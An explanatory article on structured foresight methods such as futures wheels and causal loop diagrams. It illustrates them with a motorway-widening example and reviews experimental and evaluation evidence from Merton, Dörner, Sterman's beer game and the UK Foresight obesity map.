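# Structured foresight techniques for finding second- and third-order consequences

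## Knock-on effects and why planners miss them

Structured foresight techniques are organised methods for working out a plan's indirect effects before anyone acts on it. The main ones are the futures wheel, the causal loop diagram, cross-impact analysis, system dynamics and agent-based simulation. A consequence analysis is any organised attempt to list and weigh a plan's direct and indirect effects in advance, with or without one of these techniques. In the nineteenth century, the French economist Frédéric Bastiat, quoted by the online economics library Econlib, already held that a bad economist looks only at a policy's visible effect, while a good one also considers effects that take foresight to find.

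A transport department might propose adding a lane in each direction to a city's main commuter motorway, which jams every weekday morning. The first-order consequence, or direct effect, is faster trips. Some people who used to leave early, take the train or stay at home then start driving in the rush hour because the trip is faster. This is a second-order consequence, an effect of an effect. The extra cars slow the road down again, which is a third-order consequence. The order counts causal links and doesn't measure importance, since the third-order consequence here may defeat the purpose of the plan.

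The example also contains a feedback loop, a chain of causes in which a change ends up affecting itself. Less congestion attracts more drivers, who bring the congestion back. This is a balancing loop because it counteracts the original change. A reinforcing loop strengthens the change, as when extra driving leads developers to build suburbs that people can reach only by car, which adds more driving. Loops are hard to see partly because some effects are delayed, since the new lane speeds up trips on the day it opens but households take years to move.

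Delay often comes from accumulation. A stock is a quantity that builds up, such as cars in a queue, and a flow is the rate at which it fills or drains. Suppose the motorway can carry 1,000 cars every ten minutes.

| Ten-minute period | Cars arriving | Cars getting through | Queue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 600 |
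| 5 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 6 | 800 | 1,000 | 500 |

The queue keeps growing for another twenty minutes after arrivals peak in the third period, because it grows whenever more cars arrive than leave. An official who watched only arrivals would think the problem was easing while it was still getting worse.

Every analysis also has a system boundary, which separates what it includes from what it leaves out. If the department studies only the widened stretch in its first year, it will find faster trips and record a success. It will miss the later return of congestion, as well as systemic effects, which are changes in how the whole system behaves, such as a city gradually rearranging itself around the car.

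### What happened when American cities added roads

Economists call the extra driving induced travel. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Can We Build Our Way Out of Urban Traffic Congestion?* defines it as the increase in vehicle miles travelled that results from an increase in highway capacity, and traces the idea to work by Anthony Downs in 1962.

*The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) provides the best-known estimate of how the amount of driving in US cities responds to the length of road lanes. Driving on interstate highways rose in proportion to lane kilometres, while driving on other types of road probably rose slightly less than proportionally. The extra driving came from current residents driving more, commercial traffic and people moving in. Little of it had shifted from other kinds of road, so the new lanes did not bring much relief elsewhere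 in the network either.

The finding is discouraging for the plan because when driving grows in proportion to road space, traffic per lane stays the same. Let V = k × L^ε, where V is vehicle-kilometres driven, L is lane-kilometres of road, k is a constant, and ε, the elasticity, measures how strongly driving responds to road space. Traffic per lane is then V/L = k × L^(ε−1). If nobody changed their habits, ε would be 0, and 10% more lanes would reduce traffic per lane by about 9%. At ε = 0.8, the reduction would be only about 2%. At ε = 1, which is proportional growth, there would be no reduction, and Duranton and Turner conclude that more roads are unlikely to relieve congestion.

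The result describes city-wide networks, so one widened road may do better or worse than the average. When congestion returns, drivers don't get the promised faster journeys, but the road still has some value to the people who make the additional trips.

### Unintended is not the same as unanticipated

People often treat "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms, but the first concerns what planners want and the second what they know. Construction noise is an unintended effect of widening a road, and every planner anticipates it. The return of congestion is also unintended, but whether it is unanticipated depends on the planner. The idea of induced travel has been in print since 1962, so a department surprised by the congestion has overlooked available knowledge. The difference matters for judging foresight techniques, because a better diagram cannot fix the problem when a department knows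 congestion will return and builds anyway for the jobs or votes that construction brings.

In his 1936 paper "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", the American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave five reasons why people fail to anticipate the consequences of their actions. Econlib describes the paper as the first and most complete analysis of unanticipated consequences.

- **Ignorance.** The planner lacks the relevant knowledge, for example how many households would drive if the road were faster. Finding out costs time and money, so some ignorance is a reasonable choice.
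- **Error.** The planner has information but reasons badly from it. A common case is habit: the last widening worked, in a town that was losing population, so the next one should work too.
- **Imperious immediacy of interest.** The planner wants the immediate result so much that later effects get no attention. Drivers are angry now.
- **Basic values.** The planner holds that the action is right in itself, and so does not ask what follows from it.
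- **Self-defeating prediction.** The forecast itself changes what people do. If the department announces that the motorway will flow freely, firms may move next to it and fill it.

Structured techniques most directly address ignorance and error. They may also reduce the influence of immediate interest, because they require someone to write down a few later effects. It is less clear how they could address values.

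### How people manage without help

Merton worked by argument and example. Later researchers put people in charge of small simulated systems and watched where their reasoning broke down.

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner had participants run a developing country in one computer game and Lohhausen, a small central European town, in another. *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* ("Thinking and acting under uncertainty and complexity"; Dörner, 1983) describes how the mayors of Lohhausen heard about problems ranging from high youth unemployment and poor transport links to a swimming pool that needed new tiles. They could ask any question and take any decision. The experimenters entered the decisions into the computer, which calculated the effects on the town's capital, production, housing, unemployment and public satisfaction over 120 simulated months. *Dietrich Dorner*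 (2008), a blog summary of Dörner's later book, says that there were 48 mayors and that many of them ruined the town's economy.

Dörner compared the best players with the worst and found that the poor players attacked whichever problem was most conspicuous, then dropped it when another caught their eye. They made fewer decisions and didn't connect them to one another. Good players decided early what they wanted, stayed with a topic longer, and backed each main measure with supporting ones. They also stopped more often to examine their own thinking. Neither intelligence nor educational background explained who did well, and scientists did no better or worse than people from the humanities.

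These studies provide more observation than proof. *Notes on the logic of failure* (2016), a reader's commentary on the book, recommends treating the town and country games as exploratory because the analysis came after the fact and the experimenters seem to have had much room to influence which behaviour succeeded. Comparing players at the extremes also makes the contrast look sharper than it would across all players.

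The beer distribution game shows delay and feedback more clearly. MIT developed it as a teaching exercise, and Sterman used it as an experiment in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. Four players act as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a supply chain. Each week they ship beer to the customer below them and order more from the supplier above, and the beer arrives some weeks later. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The only disturbance is in consumer demand, which rises from four cases a week to eight in week 5 and stays there. Only the retailer sees this demand, and players may not confer.

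Sterman collected 48 games with 192 players, discarded those with bookkeeping errors, and analysed 11 games with 44 players. The players ranged from undergraduates to senior executives. Average team costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that Sterman had tuned by simulation. Consumers never wanted more than eight cases a week, yet factory orders climbed to an average peak of 32. Shortages turned into gluts as the orders came in.

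The cause shows up in the rule that best described the players' behaviour, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in their orders:

orders = expected demand + α × (target − stock in hand − β × beer already on order)

Here α is the share of the gap that a player tries to close each week, and β is the share of beer already on order that the player takes into account. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players had a β above two-thirds.

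A small calculation shows why this is so damaging. Suppose a factory is 30 cases short and deliveries take three weeks. One of Sterman's factory players had an α of 0.65 and a β of zero. If nothing else changed, that player would order 19.5 extra cases in each of the three weeks before the first delivery, or 58.5 in all, nearly double the shortage. With a β of 1, the extra orders would be 19.5, 6.8 and 2.4, or just under 29 in all.

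Afterwards Sterman asked players to sketch consumer demand. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then fell, and they blamed customers for it, though they had caused it themselves. Many told Sterman they needed better demand forecasts. Their mistake is perhaps the most troubling result for planning, because people who think the cause lies outside the system have no reason to look for a loop that runs through their own decisions.

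The factor of ten should be read with some care. Sterman tuned the benchmark rule on the demand pattern that the players were meeting for the first time, which gave it the benefit of hindsight. On the other hand, the discarded games tended to be slightly worse, so the sample makes the players look a little better than they were. The swings themselves look robust, since Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that they persisted even when every player knew the distribution of consumer demand. Gonzalez and Lebiere report that people learn in the beer game, which Sterman had doubted. That is encouraging for anyone who repeats a decision often, as a stock manager does every week, but less so for city planners, because a city widens a given motorway perhaps once in a generation.

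Both games are complicated, so overload could explain why people do badly at them. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) used a task that removed nearly every source of overload. They gave 173 graduate students, most of them at MIT, a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a department store each minute for half an hour. The task had one stock, one inflow and one outflow, with no feedback or delay. All the students had studied calculus. About 95% could say when the most people entered and when the most left, but only 44% could say when the most people were in the store, and 31% when the fewest were. Finding when the store was fullest takes no arithmetic. It is fullest when the two lines cross, because until then more people are entering than leaving.

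The most common wrong answer was the minute when entries exceeded exits by the most. The researchers call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock has the same shape as its flow. Someone who applied it to the motorway table would put the longest queue in the third period.

Cronin and colleagues then tried to remove the difficulty, using further groups of students. Presenting the data as bar charts, tables or plain text did not reliably help, nor did cutting the data to twelve minutes. Replacing the store with a bathtub made no significant difference. In another version, participants could leave an hour-long session as soon as they had all the answers right, and 16% identified the minute when the store was fullest at the first attempt. Even in a warm-up exercise with ten people entering and five leaving every minute, 18 of 37 participants gave wrong answers, and most of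 those 18 wrote that the store held five people throughout.

Other researchers dispute the diagnosis. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that the way the problem presents its data may conceal what people understand. But *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* reproduced the error with 400 participants while testing two simple remedies. The dispute has limited practical importance for planners because traffic data usually arrive as the kind of minute-by-minute counts that cause the error.

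These experiments measured how well people control or interpret a system, not how well they list the consequences of a plan. Applying the results to a transport department is therefore a plausible inference. The experiments also do not show whether a structured method corrects the errors, but other researchers have tested that directly.

### What counts as catching an effect

A long list of possible effects will nearly always include some that come true, so a method should count as catching an effect only if it names the effect before it happens, and specifically enough that someone could check the prediction or act on it. "Within five years of opening, rush-hour speeds will be back to today's level" meets this standard because it can turn out wrong, whereas "The scheme may affect travel patterns" is too vague.

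False alarms, meaning predicted consequences that do not occur, make a foresight method less useful. Suppose a road scheme has ten important indirect effects. One team predicts 60 effects, including six of the ten, while another predicts 12, including five. The second team's list is probably more useful, because nine in ten of the first team's predictions were false and a busy official cannot tell which six to act on.

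A technique's results also need to be compared with unaided judgement. If a competent planner with a notepad would have found four of the second team's five effects, the technique added one. Many accounts of successful foresight omit this comparison, so readers can't tell whether the method helped find the effects or the people using it already knew about them.

Merton's self-defeating prediction complicates the scoring. If the department responds to the warning about rush-hour speeds by introducing a toll, congestion may never return, and a correct warning will look like a false alarm. A fair scorer therefore treats any such prediction as a claim about what will happen if the plan goes ahead unchanged.

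The five techniques address different parts of the difficulty. A futures wheel has people work outward from the plan in rings, so that they do not stop at the direct effect. Causal loop diagrams make them look for chains of cause and effect that loop back to their start, which beer game players missed. Cross-impact analysis uses conditional probabilities (the probability of one event given that another has occurred) to handle uncertain events that affect one another's chances. In system dynamics, the analyst quantifies stocks, flows and delays, and a computer calculates the accumulation that MIT students got wrong. Agent-based simulation starts from individual drivers or households with their own rules of behaviour and produces collective patterns, such as traffic jams, that none of them intended.

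## How a futures wheel maps consequences

A futures wheel is a diagram with a plan in the middle and its first-, second- and third-order consequences in successive rings around it. Jerome Glenn invented the method in 1971, as a student at the Antioch Graduate School of Education, and published it in 1972. It spread through workshops on curriculum development at the University of Massachusetts, and consultants soon adopted it.

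Glenn (2021), in *The Futures Wheel*, describes the method as a kind of structured brainstorming. It goes like this:

1. The group writes the plan in the middle of a sheet of paper.
2. The leader asks what necessarily goes with the plan, and writes each answer at the end of a short spoke. These answers form the first ring.
3. The leader tells the group to forget the plan, and asks for the most likely effects of each entry in the first ring. These form the second ring.
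4. The group does the same with each entry in the second ring to make a third.
5. The group goes back over the whole wheel and edits it to make it more realistic.

Setting the plan aside is the unusual part of the procedure. People who keep thinking about a wider motorway will probably keep listing its effects, but if they think only about train passengers who have started to drive, somebody may wonder what happens to the train company.

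*The Futures Wheel*, Bengston's 2015 research note for natural resource managers, adds some practical rules. Groups should have four to six members with varied ways of thinking. An entry belongs in the first ring only if it follows from the plan with no event in between. "Congestion returns" would not belong there, because new drivers have to arrive first. The group should finish each ring before starting the next. Bengston warns that following one chain straight to the third ring leads to linear thinking and poorer insights, though he doesn't test this claim.

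Glenn describes two ways of deciding what goes on the wheel. In the quick version, people call out consequences with little or no evaluation and remove the weak ones later. In the slow version, the group discusses each suggestion first and enters it only if everyone finds it plausible. Peter Wagschal called this the "rule of unanimity" in a 1981 article. He argued that groups otherwise reach conclusions "so speculative as to be of little worth" for comparing possible futures.

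Free listing lets in more false alarms, while requiring unanimity allows any one member to block a real effect. Suppose one person in the road department's group used to work for the train company and knows that it cuts services after quite small losses of passengers. A single colleague who finds this far-fetched can keep it off the wheel, even though only the former employee knows about it. Bengston favors openness and wants even remote possibilities included. Neither he nor Glenn reports a comparison of the two approaches, so it is unclear which one catches more real effects.

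### A wheel for the motorway

The table below shows what a small wheel for the plan to widen the commuter motorway might contain, with one column for each ring. A real group would produce many more entries.

| First ring | Second ring | Third ring |
|---|---|---|
| Rush-hour trips get faster | Some train passengers start to drive | The motorway slows down again |
| | | The train company loses fares and runs fewer trains |
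| | Some households move farther out | Developers build suburbs that people can reach only by car |
| | | City schools lose pupils |
| Building work closes lanes for two years | Drivers cut through residential streets | Residents press the council to block those streets |
| | Some drivers try the train | The train company gains regular passengers |
| The department spends money it had planned to use elsewhere | Repairs to local roads fall behind | More drivers claim for pothole damage |
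| | The city postpones new bus lanes | Some bus passengers buy cars |

The first entry in the third column undoes the first entry in the first column. This balancing loop defeats the plan, but the layout doesn't mark it as more important than the pothole claims, so somebody in the group has to notice it. Glenn's own example of a loop is also about roads. More highways lead to more drivers, who cause more congestion, which leads to still more highways. He suggests that a group can use a wheel to spot such loops and then build a formal model of them.

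The wheel also shows the train company both losing and gaining passengers. Glenn accepts that wheels can contain contradictory entries. He cites a wheel that the consultant David Snyder made with the US National Security Agency about its growing software costs. "More control" appeared in one place and "less control" in another. Glenn thinks such a contradiction may be useful, because it pointed to a question that the agency's managers could answer either way. The European Commission's *Futures Wheel workshop*, a guide last updated in September 2026, also allows inconsistent entries, since the same change could lead to different outcomes.

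That is reasonable for a first discussion, but a planner still needs to know whether the train company ends up with more passengers or fewer. This depends on how many people switch each way and for how long. A planner can use a basic wheel to identify the question, but the wheel doesn't help much in answering it because it contains no quantities.

Some entries also have more than one cause. People who switch from buses and people who switch from trains both add to the traffic, so the group could draw a line from "Some bus passengers buy cars" to "The motorway slows down again". To handle such links, Snyder drew single lines to first-order consequences, double lines to second-order ones and triple lines to third-order ones. An effect's order depends on the path that leads to it, so the need for more software funding was both a first-order and a third-order consequence on his wheel.

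### Too many entries and too many links

A complete wheel, according to Bengston, typically has about five second-order entries for each first-order entry, and five third-order entries for each of those. If the first ring also has five entries, the total is

5 + 25 + 125 = 155.

Real wheels come close to five branches per entry. Bengston reports one about the ageing of forests in the northern United States that had 5 entries in the first ring, 26 in the second and 122 in the third. A wheel can be much larger when the change is broad, in which case he puts the first ring at 15 to 20 entries or more. With five branches at each step, 20 first-order entries would lead to 100 second-order and 500 third-order entries, for a total of 620.

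At one minute per entry, a group would need more than two and a half hours for 155 entries and more than ten hours for 620. The European Commission allows one to three hours for a whole workshop, and its guide says wheels usually stop at the third ring to avoid tiring people. A fourth ring would add 625 entries to the smaller wheel. Glenn warns that the diagram may become overwhelming before any pattern emerges, and that undisciplined groups end up with "intellectual spaghetti".

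The other problem is that each link in a chain is uncertain. Suppose the first-order effect has a 70% chance of happening, the second-order effect has a 70% chance if the first happens, and the third-order effect has a 70% chance if the second happens. The chance that the whole chain happens is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34%.

So a group can agree that every step is likely and still reach a conclusion that is probably false. Setting the plan aside makes this easy to miss, because people judge each step as if the previous one had already happened. Wagschal's rule doesn't remove the problem, since everyone may be right to find each link plausible. Seeing a chain spelled out in detail can also make it seem more likely.

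The chance of a third-order effect depends heavily on how likely each link is. At 90% per link, the effect has a 73% chance, and at 50% it has about a 13% chance. These figures cover only one path to the effect, so its total chance can be higher. For example, the motorway might slow down again because the city's population grows, even if no train passenger switches to driving.

Combining the two calculations gives an estimate of how many false alarms to expect. If every link on the 155-entry wheel has a 70% chance and there are no other routes to the effects, then on average 3.5 entries in the first ring come true, about 12 in the second and about 43 in the third. That makes roughly 59 correct entries and 96 false alarms, 82 of them in the outer ring, where users of the method hope to find effects that nobody expected. A 34% chance of losing a train service may well deserve attention, but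 a department can't prepare for 125 such possibilities.

### Sorting the entries

Glenn acknowledges that the basic wheel blurs both the probability of consequences and their timing. Several variants try to repair this.

The futurist Joel Barker developed the Implications Wheel, in which groups score each entry. *Evaluating a Simulation with a Strategic Exploration Tool* (Schreier, 2005) describes the scales, which run from +5 to −5 for desirability and from 1 to 9 for likelihood. People always score from a stated point of view, because a personnel manager and a trade union may want different things. On the motorway wheel, a group taking the train passengers' view might give "The train company loses fares and runs fewer trains" a −4 for desirability and a 6 for likelihood. A group taking a haulage firm's view might give the same entry a 0 for desirability.

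Bengston recommends using the scores to find likely but very undesirable entries, which people can try to make less likely, and unlikely but very desirable ones, which they can try to encourage. In the forest exercise, Bengston and Dockry had 25 forestry professionals score the outer rings and found entries of both kinds. Bengston also suggests comparing scores from different points of view.

Scores make a long list easier to handle, but a 6 on a nine-point scale does not mean a 60% chance. The group also needs to decide whether to score each entry's likelihood given the plan or given the entry before it. If people assume that the previous entry has happened, they may give a third-ring entry a 7 even though the whole chain is less likely than not.

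The UK government's *Futures wheels facilitation worksheet* assigns a period to each ring. First-order effects fall within the next year, second-order effects within two to five years, and third-order effects five to fifteen years out or later. This reminds people to think about delay, but it confuses the number of causal links with the length of time. Drivers' reactions to the wider motorway could slow traffic again within a couple of years, and this third-order effect would then arrive before some second-order ones, such as households moving farther out.

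Glenn was more worried that people would consider too narrow a range of consequences. He noticed that economists, for example, tended to list economic effects and pay less attention to cultural or environmental ones. In the late 1970s he began teaching a second version, in which the group has to consider a fixed set of areas, such as politics, culture, technology and the environment. Trainers have used it far less than the original.

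In *Reinventing the Wheel*, Epp, Moesgen and colleagues (2022) describe Future Ripples, which they designed as a quick version of the futures wheel for teams that develop new technology. In one workshop, they divided the wheel into sectors for social, technological, economic and other effects, but found that this pushed people into separate categories and hampered brainstorming. They went back to an undivided wheel and had participants tag each entry with the areas it affected, which showed the group which areas had few entries.

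In a Future Ripples workshop, each participant first collects a few signs of change. The group then chooses a "what if" question for the centre of the wheel. For each ring, people write down consequences alone for about ten minutes, then present their best two or three. The group discusses where each one belongs and moves on only when it agrees, a looser form of Wagschal's rule. At the end, participants vote for the most positive and most negative consequences and place them on a grid by likelihood and size of impact.

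In one workshop, materials scientists asked what would happen if textiles could change shape and respond to their surroundings. They thought this could lead to clothes that remember things about their wearer, and that recycled clothes might then leak private information about a previous owner. People like the method because it produces results like this one, which is specific enough for a designer to act on and would probably not appear near the top of a list of direct effects.

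### What the evaluations measured

Schreier provides the most informative figures on whether wheels change what people write down. He gave 25 MBA students who had not yet learned about the Implications Wheel half an hour to list the consequences of changes in the age and make-up of the workforce. They listed 312 items, including some duplicates; 86% were first-order, 12% second-order and 2% third-order. Few used the full half hour, and many stopped before reaching ten items. When the class later used a wheel on the same subject, it produced more than 600 items, most of them second- or third-order.

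The unaided list is useful evidence that people tend to stop at direct effects. The comparison with the wheel is weaker evidence, because by the time the students used the wheel they had been trained, were working in groups and had already thought about the subject. Schreier had no control group that spent the same effort without a wheel. The procedure also requires people to fill the outer rings, so the shift towards them is close to automatic.

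The number of entries in a wheel may mean little. The same paper reports two further wheels that Schreier's students made about a personnel management game. After he merged the teams' work and removed duplicates, each wheel had 12 first-order entries, 60 second-order entries and 300 third-order ones. It would be odd if every event had exactly five consequences, so the students were probably filling in a template.

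*Envisioning sustainable tourism futures* (Benckendorff, 2008) tested whether the method was practical for tourism research. Three groups of eight to eleven students and academics each worked through 11 or 12 trends in about 100 minutes, producing 559 items in total. Each group therefore added an item roughly every half minute, which left very little time to consider whether any of them was true. The groups also had no time to reflect on the finished wheel, so they skipped the editing that Glenn recommends.

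By Benckendorff's own assessment, participants grasped the method easily and it collected a lot of material quickly, but the material was speculative, uneven and slow to analyse. Some chains ran to five levels, and he warned that long chains drift so far from the subject that they become irrelevant. He recommended giving a group no more than five or six trends.

Epp and colleagues evaluated their four workshops mainly from their own written reflections, along with comments from outside participants and one interview. They were also most of the participants in the first three workshops. They concluded that the method helps teams imagine varied and plausible futures, and the leader of the materials scientists said that the wider picture had helped in preparing a research proposal. Epp and colleagues acknowledge that they both took part in and evaluated the workshops, and say that the method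 still needs testing with teams that none of them belongs to or leads.

The studies measured how many consequences people listed, how far out these were, and how participants and researchers felt about the exercise, so they don't show whether the entries were right. A good session may not guarantee that they are. Glenn says that a wheel is no better than the collective judgement of the people who make it, and warns that they may mistake a correlation for a cause. For example, a group might write "House prices rise" next to "Rush-hour trips get faster" because towns with wide roads tend to have expensive houses. But perhaps those towns were growing, and growth brought both the roads and the prices. If everyone had the same towns in mind, the group could agree on the link without noticing the mistake.

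None of these evaluations compared a wheel's entries with what happened later. A brief search found no study that did, though one may exist.

Part of the reason may be that many futurists don't see accuracy as the goal. According to *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), an article written from inside the profession, futurists asked about their track record often first try to steer the conversation away from accuracy and towards how they help clients think and act differently. Glenn holds that truth does not apply to the future, and both he and Bengston consider it a mistake to read a wheel as a prediction.

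This is a fair defence of the wheel as a way to start a discussion, but it doesn't help an official who has 155 entries, can fund responses to three of them, and needs to know how often such entries come true.

Vague wording also makes a wheel's consequences hard to check. Bengston gives "More political influence on forest management decisions" as an example of an important and non-obvious third-order result, but it has no date or amount. "Reduced watchable wildlife tourism" is easier to check because somebody could count visitors, though it still needs a place and a deadline.

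A group could add these details during the editing step with little extra work, then check the wheel some years later. Some existing wheels are already old enough for a rougher check. For example, Schreier's students made a wheel in 2004 about workforce changes that forecasters expected from 2008 onwards, and he offered readers copies of the complete wheel.

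## How causal loop diagrams show feedback

A causal loop diagram shows how quantities affect one another, using named variables connected by arrows. Each variable appears only once, so a chain of effects that returns to its starting variable forms a visible loop, unlike on a futures wheel.

A variable has to be something that can rise or fall, such as "journey time", not an event, such as "the motorway opens". An arrow means that a change in the variable at its tail causes a change in the variable at its head. A plus sign on the arrow means the two change in the same direction, and a minus sign means they change in opposite directions. Two short strokes across an arrow, or the word "delay", mark an effect that takes a long time to appear.

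The number of minus signs in a loop determines its type. An even number, including zero, makes a reinforcing loop, and an odd number makes a balancing one. This is because each minus sign reverses the direction of the change, and two reversals cancel out.

The plan to widen the commuter motorway involves at least four loops. "Appeal of driving" here means how attractive driving is compared with taking the train or staying at home.

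| Loop | Links | Minus signs | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver loop | Traffic →(+) journey time →(−) appeal of driving →(+) traffic | 1 | Balancing |
| Train loop | Appeal of driving →(−) train passengers →(+, delay) train services →(−) appeal of driving | 2 | Reinforcing |
| Suburb loop | Traffic →(+, delay) suburbs built around the car →(+) traffic | 0 | Reinforcing |
| Department loop | Journey time →(+) pressure to widen →(+, delay) lanes →(−) journey time | 1 | Balancing |

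The driver loop brings the congestion back. The train loop is a reinforcing loop, which strengthens a change in either direction. If people start leaving the trains, the company cuts services, which drives more passengers away and makes the congestion worse. If the loop started with a better timetable instead, it would draw people off the road.

Beginners often get the signs wrong by tracing the whole loop at once. Someone who thinks "journey time falls, so the appeal of driving rises" may write a plus because of the word "rises". George Richardson, in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited* (1997), advises taking each arrow separately and always imagining an increase at its tail. Variable names also affect the signs. If the department replaced "journey time" with "average speed", the arrows into and out of it would both change sign, and the driver loop would still be balancing.

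Leaving out a variable can be a more serious mistake. Glenn's loop from highways to drivers to congestion and back to highways has no minus signs, so it looks reinforcing and implies that congestion gets worse with every new road. Adding journey time splits it into two balancing loops, the driver loop and the department loop. The department keeps adding lanes to shorten journeys, and drivers keep using up the time saved. The network can therefore grow for decades while congestion only returns to its old level, which fits the proportional growth in driving that Duranton and Turner found.

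### What the signs leave out

All four loops act at the same time, and the diagram doesn't show which is strongest. If the train loop is weak and drivers are slow to change their habits, commuters may enjoy faster trips for years. If the train company cuts services early and deeply, so many passengers may switch to driving that the motorway ends up slower than it was before the widening. Both outcomes fit the same diagram, even though only the first would justify the scheme.

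Which loop is strongest can also change over time. Richardson (1984), in *Loop Polarity, Loop Dominance, and the Concept of Dominant Polarity*, noted that people often discussed these shifts without defining them precisely. For a simple loop with one stock, x, and one inflow, ẋ, he defined the loop's type as the sign of dẋ/dx. The loop is reinforcing if a larger stock speeds up the inflow, and balancing if it slows the inflow.

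Richardson's 1997 paper illustrates this with a simple epidemic in which nobody recovers. Sick people infect others, who then infect more people, which is a reinforcing loop. Each infection also leaves fewer people who can still catch the disease, which is a balancing loop. Suppose a town has 1,000 people and the number of new infections a week is 0.0008 × sick × susceptible.

| Sick | Susceptible | New infections a week |
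|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 72 |
| 300 | 700 | 168 |
| 500 | 500 | 200 |
| 700 | 300 | 168 |
| 900 | 100 | 72 |

Here ẋ = 0.0008 × x × (1,000 − x), where x is the number of people sick, so dẋ/dx = 0.0008 × (1,000 − 2x). This is positive until 500 people are sick and negative afterwards, so the reinforcing loop dominates up to that point and the balancing loop dominates after it. The signs on the diagram stay the same throughout, so finding the turning point takes a formula. This is why system dynamics turns such diagrams into equations.

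The same table shows a flaw in the notation that Richardson described in *Problems with causal-loop diagrams* (1986). The arrow from new infections to sick people carries a plus sign, which should mean that the two rise and fall together. But as new infections fall from 200 a week to 72, the number of sick people keeps rising from 500 to 900. This happens because new infections are a flow that adds to the stock of sick people, even while the flow is shrinking.

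According to Richardson, every complete loop contains a stock, so at least one of its arrows has this problem. In the department loop, the arrow from pressure to lanes has it. If drivers stop complaining, the department may stop building, but it won't dig up the lanes it has already built. Someone who takes the plus sign literally will therefore make the stock-and-flow mistake that Cronin and colleagues found.

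One repair is to define a plus sign to mean that an increase in the first variable makes the second higher than it would otherwise have been. Richardson accepts that this is logically sound but thinks it hides the real reason for the problem, which is that one quantity accumulates and the other does not. He prefers to let a plus sign mean either "adds to" or "changes in the same direction", and to draw boxes around the obvious stocks. He objects most to a popular variant that labels arrows "S" for same and "O" for opposite, because nobody would read "S" as "adds to".

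### The UK obesity map

In October 2007 the British government's Foresight programme, which studies long-term policy problems, published a causal loop diagram of the causes of obesity. The diagram has 108 variables and 304 arrows. Vandenbroeck, Goossens and Clemens describe in *Tackling Obesities* how they built it through four workshops with experts.

Three linked loops sit at the centre of the diagram. In the basic balancing loop, a person who runs low on energy feels a need for it and makes an effort to eat or rest, which restores the supply. A reinforcing loop represents habits and institutions that people developed when food was scarce, and that keep them accumulating energy after the need has gone. Another balancing loop represents conscious control. The other variables, from portion size to how walkable a neighbourhood is, affect these loops directly or indirectly.

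Small parts of the map are clear and informative. For example, demand for convenience leads manufacturers to sell more convenient food, people who eat it lose their cooking skills, and their demand for convenience grows. The whole map is much harder to use. Each variable has an average of 2.8 outgoing arrows, so following every arrow from a typical variable gives about 22 routes after three steps and about 177 after five. Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded system dynamics, thought that people could not predict how a system with only five stocks would behave by looking at its diagram.

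Vandenbroeck and colleagues made the map more manageable by producing 34 maps, most of which highlight one part of it. They also looked for places where policy might have a large effect, and picked out four key variables near the centre: physical activity, dietary habits, the brain's control of appetite, and the conflict people feel between what they want to eat and what is good for them. Forty variables link directly to these four, and going back one more step raises the count to 84 of the 108. Because so much of the map is within two steps of the key variables, closeness to them doesn't help much in choosing a policy.

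A variable may have many arrows because it is influential or because researchers have studied it more. Vandenbroeck and colleagues acknowledge that the number of variables in each part of the map partly reflects how much evidence was available. When they searched for further hubs, they found none for physical activity, which they attribute partly to thin research. They also warn that changing a hub could have a very large effect or almost none.

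The team had a small group of experts rate the strength of the links from 0 to 5. The experts left some links unrated because they lacked information. Few of the links between the outer variables and the centre received a high rating, and no unbroken chain of strong links ran from the wider social context to the centre. Futures wheels have a similar problem with long chains, since each weak link reduces the effect that reaches the end.

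The map also omits delays, and its makers did not establish which of the central loops dominates. It doesn't show the net effect when one factor has opposing effects. For example, higher purchasing power reduces physical activity by leading people to drive more, but it also gives them better access to sport. The system boundary excludes existing policies and the health effects of obesity, so the map would leave out a loop in which illness caused by obesity makes exercise harder.

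The map's makers placed a shortlist of 17 policy options on it to see which parts each one would affect. They did not intend the map as a forecast. The options reached nearly every area, but apparently not the food industry's pursuit of growth and profit, or the group of variables around stress and lack of time. Those gaps would probably have been harder to see in a plain list of the policies.

The map became well known. *Converging perspectives on the processes exacerbating adolescent obesity* (Aguiar et al., 2025) calls it seminal, and *Dusting off Foresight's obesity report* (Government Office for Science, 2017) says that England's first obesity strategy openly drew on the project's approach. The 2017 article also says that people sometimes "derided" the map for its complexity, and calls it foolish to credit the report with the modest improvements that followed. The map's makers concluded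 that only broad, long-term action would work, which may be right, but almost any diagram with 304 arrows would lead to the same conclusion.

### Drawing the diagram as a group

In group model building, people with a stake in a problem draw the diagram together with a facilitator's help. The main argument for it is that each person usually knows only part of a loop. Drawing the train loop, for example, may take both a road engineer who knows how traffic responds to a new lane and a manager at the train company who knows how many passengers it can lose before it cuts services.

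The facilitator puts a suggested variable on a screen or whiteboard, asks what affects it and what it affects, and often adds an arrow only when everyone agrees. One sceptic can then keep a real link off the diagram, as with Wagschal's rule of unanimity.

*Techniques to enhance the public policy impact of qualitative system dynamics models* (Veldhuis, Smits-Clijsen and van Waas, 2023) describes a project for the Dutch government on the social effects of the COVID-19 pandemic. Between 27 and 38 civil servants and researchers attended each of four three-hour online sessions in early 2021. They began by listing effects and possible causes, spent two sessions correcting and extending a draft diagram, and finished by discussing problem areas and what to do about them.

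The organisers also kept a table of every suggested effect, marking each as "observed" if a source had data on it and as an "assumption" if it came from expert opinion. Other groups could easily do the same. The table is useful because an arrow based on a survey looks the same on a diagram as one based on a guess.

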